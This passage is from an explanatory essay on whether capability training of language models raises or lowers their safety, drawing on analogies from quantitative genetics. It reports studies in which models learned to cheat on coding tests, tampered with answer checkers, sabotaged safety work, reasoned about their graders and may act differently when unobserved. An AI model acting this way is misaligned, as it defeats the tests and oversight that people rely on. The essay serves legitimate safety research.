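Cho and colleagues also offer a theory of why safety should hold up under training. Like the Price equation, it ties the change in safety to a covariance, here between an answer's safety and a weight that grows with the answer's chance of being correct. If the two are independent, safety doesn't change. No answer to a request for help with fraud earns a maths reward, so the theory predicts no change on that prompt. But it assumes that training reaches the best possible behaviour on each prompt separately, so it leaves out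 the side effects of maths training on other prompts. The falls in the table and the falls in refusal that Lu and colleagues found after arithmetic training suggest that these side effects exist.

### When a model can cheat on the task

Automatic checks can be wrong, and a model may find a way to pass a programming test without solving the problem, which is a form of reward hacking. The best-known experiment on its side effects is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic. They gave a model knowledge of ways to cheat, then trained it in some of the company's own programming environments, where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat. According to the summary in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), at about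 the same point in training it also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety work.

Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad habit to general bad behaviour emergent misalignment. Training did not reward sabotage, so the sabotage is a correlated response within one lineage. MacDiarmid's team reduced the misalignment with more varied safety training and with "inoculation prompting", in which the training prompt explicitly permits the cheating so that the model doesn't learn to cheat against instructions.

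Other laboratories can't repeat the exact experiment, because the model and its training environments are private. When they tried with open models, these usually learned to cheat, but broader misalignment appeared in some runs and hardly at all in others.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) did find emergent misalignment in Llama-3.3-70B. The study trained the model on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which it could pass by quitting before the tests ran or by copying in the expected outputs. Some versions had first been trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but these documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. The study also trained control models in an environment without the loopholes, which separates the effects of cheating from those of programming practice.

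Whether a model learns to cheat also depends on its earlier training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) uses a task in which a model can either solve a maths puzzle or tamper with the program that checks the answer. Models learned to cheat when as little as 1% of their supervised fine-tuning examples showed cheating. Later reinforcement learning amplified the cheating and spread it beyond the original task. A developer may not know that a model has learned to cheat before reinforcement learning makes the behaviour common.

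Models can also find loopholes that nobody has shown them. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learned to exploit hidden flaws in four kinds of game without being told to. OpenAI reports a related change in o3 and its newer commercial models, which reasoned more about how a task is graded or overseen as capability-focused reinforcement learning went on. Such reasoning isn't harmful in itself, but a model that thinks about its grader may behave differently when it believes nobody is checking.

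Given these experiments, a developer's safety forecast should depend on the quality of the tests used in training. Several weeks of programming practice could raise a coding benchmark score by similar amounts whether the tests were sound or flawed, but the effects on safety could be quite different.

### Rewarding safety and measuring capability

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI reversed the experiment, selecting for safety and measuring the effect on capability. They wrote conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields, such as medicine, law and engineering. One model's reinforcement learning used 5% these conversations and 95% OpenAI's standard mix. A baseline from the same starting point used the same amount of computation on the standard mix alone.

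On new conversations that test seven of the 15 traits, the model's average score was 0.607, compared with 0.406 for the baseline. The model also did better on 44 of 53 tests of safety and helpful behaviour, with no loss of capability. The average improvement over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were significant.

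| Capability benchmark | Baseline | With 5% safety training | Difference (95% interval, points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.715 | 0.762 | +4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
| Competition maths (HMMT) | 0.662 | 0.710 | +4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 0.234 | 0.305 | +7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
| Instruction following | 0.164 | 0.176 | +1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

The gains in science and software engineering are surprising, because the model had slightly less ordinary training than the baseline. They may partly be due to chance, since the comparison uses only one pair of runs, and even runs with the same recipe can differ. The safer conclusion is that this amount of safety training did not measurably reduce capability.

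As a control, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the 15 traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. The safety gains therefore came from which answers the training rewarded.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that a model whose special conversations were all about health did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 tests in other areas. On programming tasks that can only be passed by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Part of the overall improvement came with more caution. The main model refused 23.9% of the prompts in the safety tests, against 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday requests, against 1.5%. When only prompts that both models answered were counted, the main model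 still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared 13 released OpenAI models on 33 safety tests, and the average correlation between pairs of tests was only 0.107. The seven-trait score had an average correlation of 0.25 with the other tests, though a few correlations were much stronger, including 0.84 with a test of deception. Training on the traits improved most of the other tests, a broader effect than these averages would probably have suggested. Safety traits therefore seem to move together more under this kind of training than they do from one released model to the next, although 13 models from one company can't give precise estimates.

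These results don't show how training for capability affects safety, because correlated responses can be asymmetric, as they were in Falconer's mice. They also don't show whether the standard mix alone made the baseline more or less safe than its parent, because the comparison is between two branches at the end of training, and both received that mix.

### Does safety training survive later training?

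A developer could do the safety training first and hope it lasts. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models to give bad medical advice. A model that had not been through reinforcement learning lost 0.36 on a test of general misalignment, while the model with the beneficial-trait training lost only 0.08. The two models also differed in how much reinforcement learning they had received, and the researchers caution that this alone could explain the result.

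Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found less protection in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a written set of rules, including rules against helping with serious harm and against cheating on tests. They then rewarded it for breaking those rules. After 60 steps of training to answer harmful requests disguised in one particular way, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of them and the rule-trained models to 60%. After 120 steps the rates were about the same. The rule-trained models also learned to cheat on programming tasks. Of their harmful answers, 92% came with written reasoning that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model.

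Rewarding violations directly is a harsher test than training on maths. Khursheed and colleagues also review work on ordinary capability training, where results differ by safety method. The effects of training against scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, weakened only slightly under further reinforcement learning for capability. Another method trains the model on documents about good behaviour before post-training, and some of its effects disappeared during later capability training.

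## Which correlation predicts which kind of selection

The comparison with genetics is only partly right, and it fails in ways that affect which correlation a developer should use. It suggests that the cross-model correlation resembles a phenotypic correlation, that the within-lineage correlation resembles a genetic one, and that only the genetic one predicts a correlated response.

### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

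The comparison holds for causes that don't pass to the next generation. Just as good feed improved both traits in the invented flock, a large budget can make a company's models more capable and safer. Another developer that trains its own model on maths doesn't get that budget or the safety data it paid for.

The comparison with genetics is weaker as a description of what researchers measure. Geneticists estimate a genetic correlation by comparing families, as Czesak and colleagues did with beetles, but a series of checkpoints from one lineage contains no separate families. The closest equivalent of a genetic correlation is the inherited correlation between pretraining runs, which the twin design could estimate.

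Inheritance also works differently in models. A model trained from a checkpoint starts with all of its parent's weights, so it is more like the offspring of an asexual organism than that of a sexual one. Pigliucci notes that in some asexual organisms, non-additive genetic variance can also contribute to the response to selection, so the whole inherited covariance matters for models.

According to *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026), AI models usually don't produce offspring by combining their parameters. In animals, genetic shuffling gradually separates traits that occur together only by chance. Without this shuffling, if one training run happens to produce a model with good code and weak refusals, its descendants will have both traits until further training changes one of them.

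The biggest difference is that developers create the variation as well as selecting from it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) contrasts DNA mutations, which are random and approximately reversible, with the directed changes that AI systems could make when they design their successors. A successor designed this way may have little in common with its parent. Human developers also direct the changes, and they can switch the goal from maths one month to safety the next. The breeder's equation assumes that selection alone changes the inherited part of a trait, so it leaves out most of what training does.

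Another possible analogy compares differences between species with variation inside a population. Model families resemble species because they have largely separate histories but often face similar pressures. Arnold, Bürger and colleagues (2008), in *Understanding the Evolution and Stability of the G-Matrix*, describe selection as a landscape with a peak at the best combination of traits. If the peak moves, a population's average tends to follow it. If the peaks for many species move in the same direction, two traits will be correlated across those species even if no genes affect both traits, like size and colour in Felsenstein's example. If AI developers all aim for greater capability and more reliable refusals, the cross-model correlation may mostly reflect their shared aims.

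This analogy also fails because developers exchange data and train on the outputs of each other's models, whereas species seldom exchange genes. Successive checkpoints are also ancestors and descendants, not members of one population. Branches from one checkpoint, or the answers one model could give, are closer to a population.

Neither analogy tells us which correlation to use in every case. The answer depends on what the selecting process copies, as the invented flock of hens shows. Selecting on weight lowered the daughters' egg number by 0.14 standard deviations through their genes. The chosen hens' better conditions had raised the hens' own egg number by 0.37. If a fraction c of this benefit also passed to the daughters, the change in their egg number would be

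−0.14 + 0.37c

With c = 0, this is the breeder's forecast. With c = 1, the daughters lay 0.23 more than the flock average, as the phenotypic correlation predicts. The change is positive when c is above about 0.38. The phenotypic correlation is therefore the right one when selection copies everything about the chosen individuals, including the effects of their environment.

### Three processes and what each one copies

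Selection on AI models happens in at least three ways, and a different covariance determines the side effects of each.

| Process | What it copies | Covariance that determines the change in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers or developers choose among finished models | The whole model, unchanged | Between growth in use and safety, across the models on offer |
| A laboratory keeps the best of several training runs | The weights of the chosen run | Between capability and safety, across those runs |
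| A developer trains one model further | The weights, which training then changes | Between the change in an answer's probability and its safety, across the answers that the model could give |

A company that switches to a more capable model also gets its safety training, so c is 1. The cross-model correlation is relevant here, although people also choose models for their price, speed or familiarity. The company can test the model before buying it instead of relying on a correlation, but the test has to be good. Wang and colleagues found that always answering "unsafe" would score 0.690 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models they tested.

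When a laboratory keeps the most capable of several runs, the expected effect on safety is i × r × σ, where r is the correlation between capability and safety across the runs, σ is the standard deviation of safety, and i is the best run's expected lead over the average run, in standard deviations of capability. If scores follow a normal distribution, i is about 0.85 for three runs, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. With r = −0.5 and σ = 3 points, keeping the best of three runs lowers safety by 1.3 points on average, and keeping the best of a hundred lowers it by 3.8. Any change that all the runs share is added to this. If the laboratory instead keeps the winning recipe and pretrains a new model with it, the covariance across recipes matters, because the new run won't repeat the chance features of the old one.

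*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a related process mathematically. In this model, agents generate variants of themselves, keep the best according to some evaluation, and continue learning from there. Generating more variants always speeds up adaptation, but if the evaluation has the wrong target, the agents reach the wrong behaviour sooner while their measured performance keeps improving.

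Further training of one model doesn't select among finished models. Researchers can't calculate the covariance that Soubki and colleagues use until after the update, so a developer who wants a forecast has to train several branches with the planned method and measure their average change from the parent.

### Three models in a market

Choosing among models and training one of them can have opposite effects. In an invented example, three models start with equal shares of usage. Users move towards the more capable ones, and then the developer of the most capable model trains it further. That model gains 10 points of capability and loses 0.6 points of safety for each point gained.

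| Model | Capability | Safety | Share before | Share after | Safety after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 50 | 33.3% | 10% | 50 |
| Y | 60 | 60 | 33.3% | 30% | 60 |
| Z | 80 | 70 | 33.3% | 60% | 64 |
| Average, weighted by usage | – | – | 60 (safety) | 65 (safety) | 61.4 |

Frank writes the Price equation in a form that fits this case:

change in average safety = Σ (change in share × old safety) + Σ (new share × change in safety)

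The first sum is the effect of users changing models, −0.233 × 50 − 0.033 × 60 + 0.267 × 70, which equals 5 points with unrounded coefficients. The second is the effect of training, 0.6 × (−6) = −3.6 points. Together they raise average safety by 1.4 points.

Across the three models, each extra point of capability goes with half a point of safety. When usage changes, average capability rises from 60 to 70 and average safety rises from 60 to 65, as this slope predicts. The prediction is exact because the three models lie on a straight line. In a real market, the effect on average safety depends on whether the models that gain users are safer than those that lose them, whatever the reason users choose them.

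The same slope does not predict the effect of training. It predicts that model Z will reach a safety score of 75 when its capability reaches 90, but the model's safety score falls to 64. An observer who saw users moving to safer models could easily miss that the most popular one was becoming less safe.

Without training, average safety could not rise above 70 even if everyone switched to model Z, because no available model is safer than that. Each point of capability that training adds to model Z lowers average safety by 0.36 points, so at that rate about 14 points would cancel the entire gain from the change in usage.

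### Ten runs from one base model

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental data on two of these processes. In the first stage, ten AI agents each had six days to turn the same base model, which has about 30 billion weights, into the best assistant they could, using data and training methods they chose themselves. The instructions for this stage did not mention safety. In the second stage, each agent received people's votes on its model's answers and had three more days to improve the model.

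Huang and colleagues measured capability mainly by progress. For each of 12 benchmarks, they calculated how much of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's own post-trained version a model had closed, then took the median. They also ran four safety benchmarks. StrongREJECT measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, FORTRESS measures risk on hostile prompts, MASK measures honesty under pressure to lie, and BBQ measures accuracy on questions that invite social bias.

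The published scores give the following rank correlations between progress and safety, with every safety benchmark scored so that higher is safer.

| Safety benchmark | Across the ten models after the first stage | Between changes during the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | −0.23 | +0.63 |
| FORTRESS | −0.75 | −0.18 |
| MASK | −0.60 | −0.68 |
| BBQ | +0.67 | +0.35 |

The first column is relevant to a laboratory that keeps the best of ten runs, and the second to a developer that trains one model further. Even among models with the same parent, the values in the two columns can differ in size or sign. Huang and colleagues note that, with ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance, and only three of the eight do. Calculating eight correlations also makes it more likely that one will exceed that threshold by chance.

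A laboratory that kept the run with the most progress would have chosen the model trained by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That model was safer than average on StrongREJECT, scoring 1.2 for harmful help against an average of 12.9 for all ten models. It was less safe than average on FORTRESS, where its risk was the highest of the ten, at 57.3 against an average of 37.2. A low FORTRESS risk isn't always good, because a model may also refuse harmless prompts. The model with the lowest risk refused 22.8% of them, while NVIDIA's version refused 2.4%.

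The second-stage correlations depend heavily on one model, which the agent MiniMax M3.1 Flash trained. Without it, the StrongREJECT correlation falls from 0.63 to about 0.50. With further training, the model's harmful help rose from 2.6 to 24.5 while its progress fell from 57% to 39%, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in the format that the benchmarks require. Its honesty score also rose by 16 points, so its safety did not change in the same direction on every benchmark.

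That model also gained 68 points over NVIDIA's version in human ratings, after adjustment for answer length and formatting. Users who chose the model they preferred would have moved towards it as it became more willing to help with harmful requests.

### The argument for the within-lineage correlation

The case for using the within-lineage correlation has three premises.

1. Future models descend from present ones.
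2. When someone selects a model, only the differences that it passes on appear in its descendants.
3. The cross-model correlation mixes differences that models pass on with differences that they don't.

The cross-model correlation can therefore be a misleading guide to how selecting for capability will change safety in future models. The within-lineage correlation should predict this better because it excludes most of the differences between developers.

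The first premise is true when a developer trains an existing model further, as in the opening case, but less true when the developer pretrains a new one.

The second premise is nearly true by definition, but it covers only inherited differences. A descendant also has new features that its own training created. In the market example, model Z's loss of 6 points didn't exist in any of the three original models, so no correlation among them could have predicted it.

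The evidence supports the third premise best. In *XL-SafetyBench*, the correlation between capability and successful attacks nearly disappeared within models. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar capability scores differ in safety between organisations.

However, the argument shows only that the cross-model correlation can mislead, not that every within-lineage correlation is reliable. Two scores can rise together over a training run because the data contained both maths problems and safety examples. To support a forecast, a within-lineage study also has to use the kind of training the developer plans and compare the trained branches with their parent or a control.

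### What else passes between models

Biologists would treat a company's data and training methods as part of the environment, but AI developers can copy both. All ten agents in *RSI Arena* used public instruction data, most often Tülu 3. One agent downloaded NVIDIA's post-trained model and trained on its answers, although the agent's final model didn't use that data. Lo and Zhao call the inheritance of learned improvements Lamarckian, after the idea that animals pass on traits they acquire during life. In their model, this inheritance lets a population adapt without waiting for a rare, already well-adapted type to spread.

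This kind of copying raises c. If a developer copies a rival's whole post-training recipe, including its safety data, the new model may move towards the rival's on both capability and safety. The cross-model correlation is then more useful than a strict comparison with genetics would suggest. If the developer copies only the maths data, the new model may gain the rival model's maths ability without its refusals. The developer in the opening case plans to add only maths and programming, so it has little reason to expect the safety that came with other companies' recipes.

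### Models pretrained from scratch

The first premise fails if descent means inheriting weights, because a newly pretrained model inherits none. Chang and colleagues found that which jailbreaks a model refuses depends much more on its pretraining run than on its data recipe. A developer that reuses its recipe for a new model therefore can't count on the new model refusing the same jailbreaks as the old one.

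Comparing successive models from one developer would give the most relevant evidence for forecasts about the next pretrained model. This keeps some of the recipe constant, but also includes whatever the developer changed between models. Wang and colleagues calculated correlations of this kind within organisations, but each rests on very few models. A developer with records of its own experiments could do better than an outsider by comparing runs in which it changed one part of the recipe at a time.

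### When developers also select for safety

Developers select on safety as well as capability. They add safety training, and they may reject a checkpoint that fails a safety test. In the matrix form of the breeder's equation, the change in safety is the sum of the direct response to selection on safety and the correlated response to selection on capability, and either response can be larger.

Suppose the developer of model Z notices that the model's safety score has fallen to 64 and adds enough safety training to raise it to 75. The released model then has a capability score of 90 and a safety score of 75, as the cross-model slope predicted. Outsiders could conclude that greater capability made the model safer, even though capability training lowered its safety score by 6 points and separate safety training raised it by 11.

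The cross-model correlation may therefore forecast the next *release* well, if developers keep doing as much safety work as before. This is a serious objection to using only the within-lineage correlation. But the cross-model correlation doesn't help a developer decide whether to skip safety work, because its forecast assumes that the work will happen.

Selection for safety is also limited by how well the test measures safety. Harris considers a case in which people decide which AI systems produce successors. If deceiving the evaluators gives a system a better chance of being chosen than its real ability would, evolution in this model favours both ability and deception. Harris suggests that objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, could reduce this risk. An objective coding test would remove one reward for deception, but it would not by itself select for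 refusing harmful requests.

### Correlations that change during training

A within-lineage correlation can also go out of date. Eshuijs and colleagues found that more capable models became less harmful than less capable ones in one training environment, but more harmful in two others. Soubki and colleagues found that some traits stopped changing after a few updates even though the models were still learning. A developer therefore cannot measure a correlation once, in one environment, and rely on it for every later run.

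Breeders have somewhat more evidence to rely on than model developers do. Arnold and colleagues found that about three quarters of published comparisons between genetic covariance matrices showed some shared structure, although selection can change the matrices quickly. There is no similar collection of estimates for language models, so we don't know whether a covariance measured in one lineage is a useful guide to another.

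If the effect of training depends on the environment, a single correlation across all released models can't be right in every environment either. This objection is a reason to measure the effect again whenever the training changes, not to use the cross-model correlation as a forecast for one model.

### Is the cross-model correlation good enough as a first guess?

Cheverud's conjecture suggests a defence of the cross-model correlation. Just as genes and environment may act through the same growth processes, pretraining on more data and further training on maths might both improve a model's general reasoning. A safety score that depends on reasoning would then rise in either case.

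This defence is most plausible for benchmarks that mainly test knowledge or reasoning. BBQ is an example, because accuracy on some of its questions rose with capability across the chat models that Ren and colleagues studied. In *RSI Arena*, BBQ scores and progress were also positively correlated, both across the ten models and between changes in the two measures during the second stage, so the cross-model correlation would have given the right direction.

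The correlation across models is a less plausible first guess for refusing harmful requests. Resistance to jailbreaks correlated negatively with capability among Ren and colleagues' chat models, but positively in the larger and newer set that Wang and colleagues used, so a developer would have to decide which set to rely on. Small sets are especially unreliable. Wang and colleagues at first used nine models and found a correlation of 0.85 between general knowledge and correctly recognising safe records in R-Judge. With 20 models, the correlation was 0.16.

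The conjecture also has much more evidence in biology than in AI. Four benchmarks and ten models are too few to test the equivalent claim for AI, which would require cross-model and within-lineage correlations for many pairs of traits, measured with the same benchmarks.

The main advantage of the cross-model correlation is that public scores cost nothing to reuse. It can help a developer decide which safety traits to test first. But direct tests are not always expensive. Huang and colleagues estimate that their whole study, in which ten agents trained a 30-billion-weight model in two stages, would cost about $47,000 at cloud prices. The developer in the opening case could briefly train a few branches on maths and compare their refusals with the parent model's. A short trial can still miss later changes, such as the sudden rise in selective harm in one of the Qwen models that Eshuijs and colleagues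 trained, so the developer would need to keep testing during the full run.
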